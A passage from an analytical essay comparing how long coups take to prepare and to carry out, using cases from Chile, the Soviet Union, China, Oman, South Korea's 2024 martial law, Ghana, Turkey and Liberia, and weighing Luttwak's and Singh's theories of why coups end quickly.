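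There is even less evidence on preparation, because no figure is available for Benin. That leaves Spain as the only failed coup with a known preparation time, and one case cannot show that longer preparation helps. Spain has the shortest minimum in the table, at 36 days, and its leaders had not agreed on who would govern. This does not establish that they failed because they hurried, since Tejero and Milans had been in contact since the previous summer, and the Chilean commanders succeeded after agreeing on a date only a day and a half ahead.

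### Months or years against hours or days

People often say that coups take months or years to prepare and hours or days to carry out. All five coups were carried out within days, and usually within hours. Preparation took months or years in Egypt and Libya if the age of the network counts as preparation. It took months in Chile on any plausible starting date, since even the latest was ten weeks before the coup. In Spain, it depends on whether preparation began with the first contact in July or the meeting in January, only five weeks before the coup. Nobody outside the conspiracy knows how long the Benin coup took to prepare.

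Three lengths of time seem to describe these coups more accurately. The conspirators had usually been in touch for months or years, they fixed the final date days or weeks ahead, and the outcome was clear within hours. As a description of planning for a particular date, the summary is wrong for most of these coups. "Days against hours" would be better for Egypt, Chile and Spain. Portugal is in between, with a month from Otelo's choice of a week in April to the first song on the radio.

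Even this may not hold for coups in general, because five well-known cases are not a representative sample. Historians know the Egyptian, Libyan and Chilean preparations in such detail partly because Nasser, Gaddafi and Pinochet each ruled for well over a decade afterwards, which gave the participants time to tell their stories and other people a reason to listen. Officers who seized power on a week's notice and lost it within a year would have left much less evidence of their preparations. The Galaxia plot allowed six days between the meeting in the café and the planned coup, and it would probably be little known today if Tejero had not tried again.

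## Are coups from inside the ruling circle prepared faster?

Officers in a provincial barracks who want to overthrow a government need allies in the capital, and they need to know where the ruler will be on the day of the coup. Members of the ruler's circle already have most of this through their jobs, so palace coups ought to take less time to prepare than military ones.

But besides posts and information, a plotter needs other people's agreement, and someone near the top of a large ruling party may need a lot of it.

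Three cases from the Soviet Union, China and Oman give a rough test. None is a pure palace coup under the definition used here, though historians often call all three palace coups. The Soviet plotters mostly followed their party's rules, the Chinese plotters arrested the acting leader's rivals, and the Omani plotters depended on British officers. Enough participants talked or left papers to date some of the preparations.

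### The Soviet Union, 1964

In the spring of 1964, Leonid Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny, two of the most senior men under the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, began sounding out colleagues about removing him. Historians usually date the start to March, which makes the preparation 196 to 226 days. The Portuguese captains, who were outside the ruling circle, took 227 days from their first large meeting.

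Few plotters could have been better placed. Brezhnev was head of state until July and a secretary of the party's Central Committee. His fellow plotter Vladimir Semichastny ran the KGB, which supplied Khrushchev's bodyguards. They could presumably have arrested Khrushchev in an afternoon. Semichastny later said that Brezhnev had considered arresting him in June, on his return from Scandinavia, and had also raised the idea of killing him. This part of Semichastny's account deserves some caution, because he had a grudge after losing his KGB post under Brezhnev in 1967.

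The plotters of 1964 spent most of the time collecting votes. In June 1957 an earlier group of insiders, led by Georgy Malenkov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, had tried to remove Khrushchev after only a few weeks of plotting. They won over seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium, the party's small ruling committee. Khrushchev replied that only the much larger Central Committee could dismiss him. His allies rushed its members to Moscow, some of them in military aircraft, and it took his side. To avoid a repeat of this, the 1964 plotters spent the spring and summer talking to members of the Central Committee, which had about 170 voting members.

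So many conversations were likely to leak, and in September a former bodyguard of one of the plotters warned Khrushchev's son. Khrushchev asked a colleague to look into the warning and went on holiday to the Black Sea.

On 12 October 1964 the Presidium met without Khrushchev, and Brezhnev phoned to call him back to Moscow, supposedly to discuss agriculture. His colleagues began accusing him on the afternoon of the 13th, and the Central Committee approved his removal on the evening of the 14th. Carrying out the coup took a little over a day, about three times as long as the military coup in Chile.

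### China, 1976

Mao Zedong died on 9 September 1976. Hua Guofeng, the premier and Mao's chosen successor, wanted to remove the Gang of Four, a group of radical politicians that included Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. According to many accounts, Hua raised the matter with Li Xiannian, a vice-premier, on about 11 September and asked him to approach the defence minister, Ye Jianying. Other accounts put the first approach as late as 21 September. The four were arrested on 6 October, so the preparation took between 15 and 25 days.

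One story would make the preparation time longer. While Mao was still alive, an old comrade supposedly asked Ye why nobody was dealing with the Gang of Four. Ye stuck up his thumb, meaning Mao, and then turned it down, meaning that they should wait until Mao was gone. Even if this is true, it sounds more like a shared wish than an agreement to plot. The story also suited later Chinese histories, which tended to play down Hua's part after Deng Xiaoping had pushed him aside.

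In late September, Hua, Li and Wu De, the party chief of Beijing, discussed calling a meeting of the Central Committee to vote the four out. Wu recalled that Li reminded them how Khrushchev had survived in 1957. They expected to win in the Politburo, the Chinese counterpart of the Presidium, but were unsure of the Central Committee, so they chose arrest. They therefore avoided canvassing, whereas the Soviet plotters had responded to the same failed coup by canvassing for months.

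An arrest needed the agreement of only about half a dozen senior people, including the general in charge of the Beijing region. The essential one was Wang Dongxing, who commanded the troops guarding the leadership's compound. The guards began at about 20:00 on 6 October, when two of the four arrived for what they thought was a meeting about Mao's collected works, and had arrested all four within about 35 minutes. The Politburo met the same night and had endorsed the arrests by about 4:00, so the coup took at most about eight hours to carry out. The radicals' supporters in Shanghai planned an armed rising but gave up about a week later, when Hua's group was already consolidating its hold.

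### Oman, 1970

Sultan Said bin Taimur ruled Oman from Salalah, in the southern province of Dhofar, where he was fighting a rebellion with an army under British officers. He kept his son and heir, Qaboos, more or less confined. Timothy Landon, a British intelligence officer who had known Qaboos at the military academy at Sandhurst, was one of the few people allowed to visit him.

British officials had talked about replacing the sultan before, but the plot itself seems to date from the summer of 1970. On 12 June rebels attacked an army camp at Izki, in the north, which suggested that the war was spreading. The coup followed 41 days later, on 23 July. Qaboos and Landon talked in private, so it is unclear when Qaboos agreed to the plot, whether during those weeks or before them.

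On the day of the coup, the son of the governor of Dhofar led a small party into the palace. Shots were fired, and the sultan apparently wounded himself in the foot. Within hours he had abdicated, and the British flew him out of the country. The coup depended on perhaps a dozen people. Colonel Hugh Oldman, who ran the sultan's defence department, and Brigadier John Graham, who commanded his forces, had to agree to it, as did a number of British officials.

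### Insiders and the number of people they need

| Case | Preparation | Execution | People who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union 1964 | 196–226 days | A little over a day | Most of the Presidium, and a majority of about 170 in the Central Committee |
| China 1976 | 15–25 days | 35 minutes to 8 hours | About six |
| Oman 1970 | About 41 days, counting from the attack at Izki | A few hours | Perhaps a dozen |

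The shortest comparable preparation times for military coups are 36 days in Spain, 50 in Portugal and 70 in Chile. Among the coups from inside the ruling circle, China's took less time to prepare than all of these, Oman's took less than Portugal's and Chile's, and the Soviet one took longer than all three. This is at best weak support for the hypothesis that insiders prepare faster. In the three insider cases, preparation time is much more closely related to the number of people who had to agree than to the plotters' seniority.

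Three famous cases cannot establish even that. In China, Hua's preparation may instead have been short mainly because his opportunity was new, since nobody could have arrested Mao's wife while Mao was alive.

### South Korea, 2024

In a self-coup the plotter already runs the government, so he should need less preparation than any other plotter. South Korea is a good test of this because prosecutors there, unlike historians of the Kremlin, could seize documents and question witnesses under oath.

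President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. He sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, where his opponents had a majority. Legislators got past them and voted to end martial law at about 1:00, and the cabinet lifted it at about 4:30. The execution took about six hours, or two and a half if counted only until the vote. The longer figure is used here because for some time after the vote nobody could be sure that Yoon would obey it.

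Yoon needed very few people to agree. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that he called eleven cabinet members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and that several later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views. Roughly six hours before the declaration, Noh Sang-won, a former military intelligence commander, told two officers about their roles in a burger restaurant. Prosecutors accused both of joining the plot, but a court acquitted them and six others in October 2026. According to Choi (2026), in *Eight senior officers acquitted over "burger restaurant meeting"*, the court accepted that Noh had named the two as head and deputy head of a new investigation unit, but not that they knew what the plan was.

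So far this fits the hypothesis well. The trouble starts with the question of when the preparation began.

The special counsel, Cho Eun-suk, whose team prosecuted Yoon for insurrection, puts the start of the planning before October 2023, at least 14 months before the declaration. The main evidence is Noh's notebook. According to Financial News' *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection* (2026), it includes step-by-step plans for martial law, appointments of generals, the schedule for parliamentary elections and plans to detain particular politicians. The prosecutors compared the entries about generals with a real reshuffle in October 2023 and concluded that the plan already existed by then. They also said that Yoon and three others, including the defence minister, worked out the details on 9 November 2024.

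The Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment on 19 February 2026 but rejected this chronology. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Insurrection Ringleader' Yoon Gets Life in First Trial*, the court thought Yoon's measures were "too crude" to be the product of long preparation and found too little specific evidence of such preparation. It also held that nobody could tell when Noh wrote the notebook. According to the special counsel, who objected strongly, the court found that the planning began only two days before the declaration.

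Four months later, different judges of the same court reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the trial of Park Sung-jae, the former justice minister, whom they sentenced to 25 years. Seoul Shinmun's *Court accepts the "Noh Sang-won notebook"* (2026) reports that they accepted the notebook as evidence and held that preparations for martial law had been going on since 2023.

A third case points to a date in between. Prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify martial law. *Ex-South Korea justice minister jailed for 25 years over martial law* (Kim, 2026) dates the flights to October 2024. The Korea Times (2026), in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, reports that the Seoul High Court cut his sentence in this case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026, but agreed that he had approved the operation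 to create the conditions for martial law. If so, he was working towards martial law at least a month before he declared it.

| Start of preparation | Who supports it | Days before the declaration | Preparation divided by execution (about 6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | Special counsel | More than 429 | More than 1,700 |
| 2023 | Court trying Park | At least 338 | At least 1,340 |
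| October 2024 or earlier | High Court, in the drone case | At least 33 | At least 130 |
| 1 December 2024 | Court trying Yoon, in the special counsel's account | 2 | About 8 |

The longest of these estimates is more than 200 times the shortest, though they all concern the same man and the same six hours.

Neither side's argument about the date is very strong. Crude measures are poor evidence of a short preparation, because people can plan badly for a long time, as the Spanish plotters of 1981 did. The match between the notebook and the reshuffle would show foresight if Noh wrote the entries before the appointments, but he could have copied down appointments that the ministry had already made. The notebook was also Noh's, not Yoon's, so even a firm date for it would not show when the two men agreed on anything.

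The courts may also disagree partly because they count different things as preparation. Yoon could have wanted martial law in 2023, tried to create a pretext for it in October 2024 and made up his mind on 1 December. Each date would then mark a different stage, much like the five possible starting points in Portugal.

More evidence might narrow the range, but a criminal court, unlike a historian, must find for the defendant when the evidence is not strong enough, even if it suspects him. The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's reasoning to this effect in a related case, in which it acquitted Yoon of lying about whether he had always planned to hold a cabinet meeting before the declaration. This rule favours a late start date for the plot, because judges leave out the months that prosecutors cannot prove, and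 the resulting chronology can look like a finding that the plot was short. The same rule makes it hard to count the plotters. In November 2026 the Supreme Court voted nine to three to overturn the conviction of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, for aiding the martial law bid. One reason, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*, was that prosecutors had not proved he knew of Yoon's plans beforehand.

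Yoon and the special counsel have both appealed against the life sentence. In October 2026 the special counsel again asked for the death penalty and argued, as before, that Yoon had been planning martial law since the second half of 2023, according to Edaily's *Death penalty sought in Yoon Suk Yeol's "insurrection" appeal* (2026). Yoon maintains that he declared martial law to warn the opposition-controlled parliament. The High Court plans to rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). The judges could well uphold the conviction without deciding when the planning began, since sending troops to paralyse parliament was an insurrection however long Yoon had planned it.

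### When does a career count as preparation?

Whether an act counts as preparation can depend on intent, as with the generals' reshuffle of October 2023. The reshuffle was preparation if Yoon wanted particular officers in place for martial law, but not if the ministry was just filling vacancies and Yoon later used whoever was there. The appointments and their usefulness on the night would be the same in both cases.

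Wang Dongxing's career is easier to classify. He was in charge of Mao's security by the 1950s, and the arrests of 1976 would have been much harder without someone in his position. His two decades guarding Mao helped the coup succeed, but they were not preparation for it, because he did not do the job in order to arrest Mao's widow. Qaboos is an even clearer example. Much of his value to the plotters came from being the sultan's heir, a position he had by birth, so the 29 years he had lived before the coup should not be counted as preparation.

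Muammar Gaddafi's years as a cadet and junior officer count as preparation time if he really joined the Libyan army to stage a coup. A reasonable test is whether the person would have taken or kept the post without the plot.

A career can become preparation for a coup partway through. If an officer joins the army for the pay and ten years later turns down a better job because he needs to keep his regiment for a coup, his preparation starts with the refusal. It also matters whose purpose an appointment serves. In July 1964, with the plot against him already under way, Khrushchev moved Brezhnev from the mostly ceremonial post of head of state to full-time work in the party secretariat. The move probably helped Brezhnev, but Khrushchev made it for his own reasons.

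Insiders can therefore prepare quickly even when the positions they rely on took decades to reach. Wang already headed the leadership's guard when Mao died, so he needed to plan less than a month ahead to arrest the Gang of Four. Someone who started with no position and had to rise to that post first would have needed to plan twenty or thirty years ahead.

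## Why is the execution over so quickly?

The military coups in Egypt, Libya, Chile, Spain and Benin all took hours or days to carry out. A government usually has far more soldiers and police than the plotters, so one would expect it to recover from the surprise and fight. Luttwak, in the 2016 edition of *Coup d'État*, attributes the speed to how slowly governments react, while Singh, in *Seizing Power*, attributes it to how quickly officers change sides. Singh offers his theory as an alternative to Luttwak's, but the two fit together fairly well, because Luttwak mainly explains why plotters have to hurry, and Singh why the losing side gives up so soon.

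### A short head start

In Luttwak's account, the plotters control only a small part of the state, and the rest of it would crush them in a fight that lasted for weeks. But a government needs time to use its strength. It first has to recognise the coup, since troops moving at night could also mean a mutiny, an insurrection or even an invasion, and each calls for a different response. Then it has to find out which units still obey it and get them to the capital. In the meantime, a small force can be stronger than the government's forces in the few places that matter.

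This advantage shrinks by the hour, so plotters have to commit everything at once. Forces they hold back today, Luttwak writes, "will be useless tomorrow". A general who loses the first battle of a war can change his tactics or retrain his soldiers, but plotters have no time to learn from experience or correct serious mistakes. The balance of forces is also so unstable that a normally minor threat can ruin them. A coup has "practically no time dimension", much like a missile strike, so plotters have to make all the important decisions while planning.

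The 1974 coup in Lisbon fits this account well. Rebel troops had been in the television studios for about two hours before anyone woke the head of government. In the attempted coup in Saigon in November 1960, the rebels lost their head start. Rebel officers took the broadcasting stations and the army headquarters, but the presidential guard kept them out of the palace. President Ngo Dinh Diem's staff used the delay to call in two infantry divisions from outside the city, and the rebels surrendered once loyal troops had surrounded them.

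Luttwak's argument is incomplete, because surprise can't explain why the rest of an army stays in barracks once the surprise is over. In Lisbon, Caetano lost with very little fighting even after he knew about the coup. Luttwak expects some of the remaining units to defect and others to choose neutrality, and he observes that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much. Both points suggest that uncommitted officers' beliefs matter at least as much as what the plotters can physically hold.

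### Officers who want to be on the winning side

On the day of a coup, most officers are neither plotters nor determined defenders of the government. Singh interviewed many officers from both sides of coups in Ghana. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of them said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They wanted to be on the winning side, both for their own interests and to protect their soldiers' lives, and they did not want to start a civil war. So they were all trying to guess what the other officers would do.

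An example with invented numbers shows how abruptly such a situation can change. Suppose an officer has to join a coup or stay loyal, and his payoffs are these:

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | 1 | −4 |
| He stays loyal | −1 | 0 |

The worst result is joining a coup that fails, since governments shoot or imprison people for that. Let *p* be his estimate of the coup's chance of success. Joining is then worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, or 5*p* − 4, and staying loyal is worth −*p*. He does better by joining if 5*p* − 4 is greater than −*p*, that is, if *p* is greater than two thirds.

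Suppose that a hundred officers have these payoffs and all put the coup's chance of success at 60 per cent. None of them joins, and the coup fails. If news raises their estimate to 70 per cent, all of them join, and the coup succeeds. Their weapons and grievances are the same in both cases. Either way, each officer will think afterwards that he chose correctly, because he did what everyone else did. Real officers have different amounts to lose, so they wouldn't all join at the same moment. But when those with less to lose join, the others have reason to raise their estimates, and the result can be much the same.

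*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) gives the general rule. If an officer gains *b* by joining a successful coup and loses *k* by joining a failed one, each compared with staying out, he joins when the chance of success exceeds *k*/(*b* + *k*). In the example, *b* is 2 and *k* is 4, so the threshold is again two thirds.

Their model also covers officers who each have a slightly different private estimate of the government's strength. As these estimates become very accurate, the coup succeeds only if the share of officers needed to overthrow the government is at most *b*/(*b* + *k*), which is one third here. A government that any 40 of the hundred officers could overthrow would therefore survive. Every officer would be better off if he joined a successful coup than if nothing happened (1 instead of 0), but none of them can count on 39 others joining.

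All the officers in the game choose at once, so it doesn't model how long a coup takes. To explain why a coup ends within hours, and not only suddenly, we also need a reason why real officers don't wait a week to see who wins. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) gives one. The winners of a coup purge the losers, so an undecided officer has a motive to declare himself early. If he waits until the result is certain, the winners may count him among their enemies. This seems right for commanders near the capital, whose choice the new rulers will notice. An officer at a remote border post can probably wait safely.

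### Making a fact

If officers back the side they expect to win, plotters can win by convincing officers that the coup will succeed. Singh calls this "making a fact". Sutton (2016), in a review also called *Seizing Power*, describes it as a bluff in which the plotters persuade senior officers that most of the army has already joined them. The claim is usually false at the time, but it becomes true as officers believe it and join.

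This is Singh's explanation of why plotters have so often wanted the radio station. An officer who hears privately that the coup is going well learns little about his colleagues, who may have heard nothing, or the opposite. If he hears it on national radio, he knows that they heard it too, and that they know he did. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and a public broadcast creates it better than many private phone calls can. In the example above, a private message might raise one officer's estimate to 70 per cent and leave him worrying that everybody else is still at 60.

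The government can use a broadcast in the same way. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* that King Juan Carlos defeated the Spanish coup of 1981 with his television address. That fits the order of events, although Tejero and Armada had fallen out before the king spoke.

A broadcast doesn't always work. Mutineers in Benin claimed victory on television in 2025 and still lost. In Venezuela in November 1992, officers could learn little from the rebels' broadcast except that the rebels were allies of Hugo Chávez. Chávez was in prison at the time for a coup that had failed in February, so the connection gave officers little reason to expect this one to succeed.

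Broadcasting may also matter less than it used to. Luttwak thinks that plotters gain little from seizing a radio station now that even small countries have a dozen stations and people get their news from social media. Singh is less sure. He told On the Media that Twitter spreads information well but privately, so it doesn't create common knowledge the way a national broadcast does. That was in 2016, though, and a video that half the country watches within an hour is surely fairly public.

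### Ghana, 1967 to 1981

Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed, and conducted roughly 300 hours of interviews with participants. Coups led by top officers succeed most often, those led by middle-ranking officers less often, and those led by low-ranking soldiers least often. Singh argues that this is because other officers readily believe a general who says the army is behind him, and the general can use his connections to control what they hear. A sergeant who says the same thing has to prove it, and his coup is more likely to turn violent. Singh also finds that coups succeed more often where earlier ones have succeeded, which he also attributes to expectations.

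Singh studied seven attempts in Ghana more closely. He classes two as coming from the top (1975 and 1978), two from the middle (1967 and 1972) and three from the bottom (May 1979, June 1979 and 1981). Only the attempts of 1967 and May 1979 failed, so the cases show little pattern by rank, and seven attempts would be too few to establish one. They are more useful for showing how officers made their decisions.

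In April 1967, a few junior officers with little more than a hundred men seized the radio station in Accra and announced that they were in charge. For some hours, almost no senior officers opposed them, because nobody could tell how much of the army supported them. Then mid-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted the plotters and arrested them. Singh treats this as a case where control of information almost made up for a tiny force. Beth Rabinowitz objects in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that it shows loyalty defeating a successful message. The case seems to support both views, since uncertainty explains why so small a group lasted as long as it did, but a few officers who didn't wait to see who would win were enough to end the coup.

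Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings led both of the 1979 coup attempts in Ghana. His mutiny of 15 May failed, and the government put him on trial. On 4 June soldiers freed him, he announced on the radio that the ranks had taken over, and they won control after a day of fighting in Accra. His rank was the same both times, so it can't explain why only the second attempt succeeded. The trial had made him famous, which may have persuaded other soldiers that enough people would follow him this time.

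### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed, although its leaders started with a large advantage. They included the vice-president, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, and they had isolated Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea. On 19 August they sent tanks into Moscow, but they did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who made the Russian parliament building his headquarters.

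In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, Yeltsin's side had far less force, so it spread misinformation. It portrayed the coup's leaders as decrepit old men without support, whose officers and soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The leaders came to doubt their own troops and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup had collapsed by 21 August, three days after they cut Gorbachev off.

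This is probably the best single case for Singh's theory, because the side with more soldiers and higher rank lost without a battle. It is also slightly awkward for him, because high rank is supposed to make success more likely and this coup by the country's most senior officials failed. He explains that they conveyed the wrong impression. That is plausible here, but the same kind of explanation could fit almost any result, since any winning plotters can be said to have looked like winners and any who lost while holding the television station can be said to have had a poor message. In a fair test, someone would rate the message before knowing how the coup ended, and neither of the reviews that discuss the Soviet case mentions such a test.

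### Newer tests and models

Turkey allows a comparison within one country, because officers acting outside the chain of command tried to seize power there four times. They succeeded in 1960 and failed in 1962, 1963 and 2016. In 1960 a colonel read the announcement on the radio himself, in the name of the armed forces. Colonel Talat Aydemir led the attempts of 1962 and 1963, and by 1963 everyone knew that he had failed before. In 2016 the plotters made a newscaster read an anonymous statement. Singh told On the Media that this lacked credibility, because a general who shows his own face must think he can succeed. Rank alone can't explain why only the 1960 coup succeeded, but expectations might. However, Singh judged the broadcast a week after the coup had failed, so his judgment isn't the kind of test the theory needs.

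Baker and colleagues fit their model to the Cline Center's data for 1950 to 2021, which include 839 country-years with at least one coup event. As a rough measure of participation, they label events coded as popular "strong" and those coded as conspiracies "weak". The strong events succeeded 87 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for events that were neither strong nor weak. All 198 weak events failed, but only because the data define conspiracies as failures. The figure for strong events is more informative, although it is better evidence about popular participation than about officers.

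In a simulation that bears more directly on Singh's theory, Baker and colleagues estimate what would have happened if people had been better informed about the strength of their governments. In a sample with 398 coup years, the number of strong attempts that failed drops from three to about one, while the number of successes stays at 173. This seems to count against the idea that information decides coups. However, their measure describes how reliable information was in a country in a given year, so it can't show who controlled the news on one particular night, which is what matters in Singh's theory. They also note that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to the way models of this kind select an outcome.

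Defenders face a coordination problem too. *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (Tyson and Smith 2016) models a regime whose opponents decide whether to attack it while its adherents decide whether to support it, with each group's choices affecting the other's. This helps explain why failed coups end about as quickly as successful ones. Loyal officers stop resisting when they start to doubt each other, and plotters surrender for the same reason, as the Soviet committee effectively did.

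*When Coups Win* raises a more basic difficulty with the evidence, which is that plotters choose when to act. They move as soon as their chances justify the risk, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and is weak evidence about the governments they attack. Capozza argues that this is why about half of all coups succeed, even though coups have become rarer. If so, the differences Singh finds between ranks may have another explanation. Sergeants may fail more often because they have less to lose and so act on worse odds, rather than because other soldiers find them less convincing. However, Capozza also reports that success is highest for the people with the least firepower, which is hard to reconcile with the view that coups are simply battles.

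### Force, crowds and loyalty

Critics of Singh mostly argue about who wins rather than why the contest ends quickly, but their criticisms matter here too because his explanation of the speed depends on expectations being decisive.

Sutton suggests that generals may succeed more often simply because they command more soldiers. Singh can point to Moscow, where the side with more soldiers lost, and to Accra in 1967, where about a hundred men nearly succeeded. But two cases can't settle a question about 471 cases, and physical control clearly matters. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, finds that plotters who capture the country's leader are significantly more likely to succeed. This is probably both because a captured leader can't give orders and because officers who hear of the capture conclude that the government is finished, but the statistics can't separate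 the two effects.

Ideology is harder to dismiss. On 26 February 1936, junior officers in Tokyo led more than a thousand soldiers in a coup, and on the first day the army's senior leaders were divided. Orbach argues that the emperor settled the matter by ordering the army to suppress the coup. Even officers who sympathised with the rebels thought his word was final. In the German plot of 20 July 1944, both sides assumed that the army would not turn against Hitler while he lived, and the plotters' supporters began to abandon the plot when news spread that he had survived the bomb.

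Singh could reply that this is still coordination. A Japanese officer who privately thought the emperor an ordinary man would still have expected his colleagues to obey the emperor, and that would have been reason enough to obey too. This is a good reply, but Singh would be conceding much of Orbach's point. Ideology then matters a great deal, because it determines which announcements officers will believe and whom they expect others to follow.

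Singh also argues that civilians hardly matter during a coup and that street protests are unlikely to stop one. The failed 2016 coup in Turkey is strong evidence against this. The attempt became public at around 22:00 on 15 July, and the plotters took over the state broadcaster. President Erdoğan escaped capture and appeared on CNN Türk by phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey: How the Coup Failed*, attribute the outcome largely to the ruling party's ability to mobilise people, which depended on its access to money and its control of the media. The crowds may well have worked partly by showing officers that the government had not fallen, which changed their expectations about whether the coup would succeed. But that would still mean civilians can influence what officers expect, so Singh's claim about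 civilians is too strong.

It also helps to have support beforehand. DW's *Coup failure* notes that the Turkish business elite and upper classes opposed overthrowing the government, and argues that the plotters would have struggled to keep power even if they had won that night. But it also says the outcome might have been very different if the helicopter team sent to seize Erdoğan had arrived a few minutes earlier. Public opinion from before a coup can also mislead. Good Authority published a forecast that Lesotho was unlikely to have another coup because most of its people rejected military rule. Singh pointed to Mali as a counterexample, and the forecaster conceded that such polls don't predict whether people will support a coup once it has happened. Citizens, like officers, may adjust to whoever seems to be in charge.

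### Can a slow coup succeed?

If both explanations are right, a coup is more likely to fail the longer it goes on. The government has more time to work out what is happening and bring in loyal troops, and officers see the delay as a sign that the plotters have less support than they said. This is consistent with the failures of the Soviet coup of 1991, which lasted about three days, and the Japanese coup of 1936, which lasted about four.

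But the causation could run the other way. Singh told On the Media that the stronger the plotters are, the quicker and less bloody their coup is. A coup with overwhelming support will be short because nobody resists it, and one with little support may be slow because it is already failing. To isolate the effect of delay, researchers would have to compare coups that started out equally strong, and they can't do that with the datasets, which don't include execution times.

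Coups are also short partly by definition. When the Spanish generals who rebelled in July 1936 failed to take Madrid, the fighting went on for nearly three years, and people call that a civil war. The generals won, so plotters who fail to seize power quickly can sometimes still gain it by winning a war, but that takes a far larger army and brings far heavier losses than a coup.

With that exception, coups do seem to need a short execution to succeed. The officers who could reverse the coup must quickly come to believe that it has won. Other things can wait, such as King Farouk's abdication in Egypt or control of the rest of Libya.

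A coup that takes only a few hours to execute is still hard to plan. Plotters who expect to have no time for corrections must settle in advance what they could leave until later in a slower operation, including who will speak for them and who will govern. Tejero and Armada had not settled who would govern. Otelo's plan for Lisbon, by contrast, filled more than one sheet of paper for each hour of the coup. Luttwak probably goes too far in saying that plotters can allow themselves no flexibility at all, since Youssef Seddik's mistake about the timetable in Cairo helped the Free Officers, but they could hardly have counted on that.

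## What fills the preparation, and can it be skipped?

Plotters can correct so little once a coup has begun that most of the work has to come before it. In *The Strategy of the Coup d'État*, the third chapter of his handbook, Luttwak notes that a government seems to fall when soldiers seize a few buildings and arrest a few politicians. He argues that this looks easy only because the plotters' "crucial achievement passes unnoticed". They have already made sure that most of the people who could use force for the government will be unable or unwilling to do so.

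The same chapter explains why a short execution tends to need a long preparation. A fast coup requires plotters to do many things almost at once, which takes many people. A conspiracy usually starts with a few, so it must first recruit the rest, mostly from the armed forces it is trying to bring over to its side. If the execution could last a month, a smaller group might manage the same work one step at a time.

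In his 2016 preface, Luttwak writes that there can be "no sudden, overnight coup without prior agreements among the plotters". Plotters have to negotiate these agreements, including by bargaining in detail over who will do what and who will get which post afterwards. If he is right, preparation can be short but can't be skipped. The coups in Liberia in 1980, Mali in 2012 and Madagascar in 2025 look like exceptions.

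### Four uses of preparation time

Plotters spend preparation time on winning people's agreement, gathering information, reaching or keeping positions, and waiting for an occasion. An officer can do all four in the same week, so preparation time doesn't divide neatly among them. But some of these activities require foresight, and so a longer planning horizon, while others require only patience.

The Soviet plotters of 1964 spent most of their time winning agreement. They needed some foresight about whose votes would matter, but each conversation was a small step, and each answer could change whom they approached next. In Portugal, the captains built much of their network while most of them wanted only to petition, so that part of the work did not require foreseeing a coup.

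Plotters also need to know which units would resist and which groups outside the army could stop them. Luttwak gives the example of the Russian railway workers' union, which helped defeat General Lavr Kornilov's attempted coup in 1917 by refusing to run the trains that were to carry his soldiers to Petrograd. Kornilov's side would have needed foresight to anticipate this, but not years of preparation. Such information goes out of date as officers change posts and opinions, so much of it is useful only near the end of the preparation.

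Getting into a position to stage a coup can take more foresight than any other preparation, or none. Gaddafi planned many years ahead if he really entered the military academy to overthrow the king. The South Korean general Chun Doo Hwan did not need to. In October 1977, under American pressure, South Korea merged three competing military security organisations into one Defense Security Command to respond better to North Korean commando attacks. When President Park Chung Hee was assassinated two years later, Chun commanded the merged organisation. He used it to remove the army's chief of staff and then made himself president. Luttwak thinks Chun could not have done this if the three organisations had still been separate. That is hard to prove, but the merger clearly helped him.

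Waiting for an occasion takes patience but very little foresight, unless the plotters try to create the occasion themselves, as South Korean prosecutors say Yoon did with his drones. When Mao died, Hua Guofeng only had to recognise his chance and be able to use it within a few weeks.

Participants do much of their waiting and rising in rank before they first agree to plot, so that time falls outside the preparation as defined here. The rest is mostly talk, so a coup without preparation would need participants who already agreed, or who could be persuaded while it was under way.

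### Liberia, 1980

In the early hours of 12 April 1980, a group of non-commissioned officers killed President William Tolbert in the Executive Mansion in Monrovia. They ended 133 years of rule by Americo-Liberians, a minority descended from black American and Caribbean settlers. At about 7:00 the radio announced that Master Sergeant Samuel Doe was in charge. In ADST's *Surviving the Coup that Transformed Liberia* (2015), an oral history interview, Julius Walker, who was running the American embassy, recalls that nobody there had heard of Doe.

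Wilfred Clarke, then deputy minister of national security, later testified that Tolbert phoned him at midnight to say he was under attack, according to *Tolbert's Top Security Officers Stood By As He was Assassinated* (2008), from Liberia's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. If the coup ended with the announcement, executing it therefore took about seven hours. Shooting went on for two days, and the CIA's *Liberia* (1980), an intelligence brief of 14 April, judged that Doe did not yet fully control the army and police. But it also called the chances of a countercoup remote, so seven hours seems the better figure.

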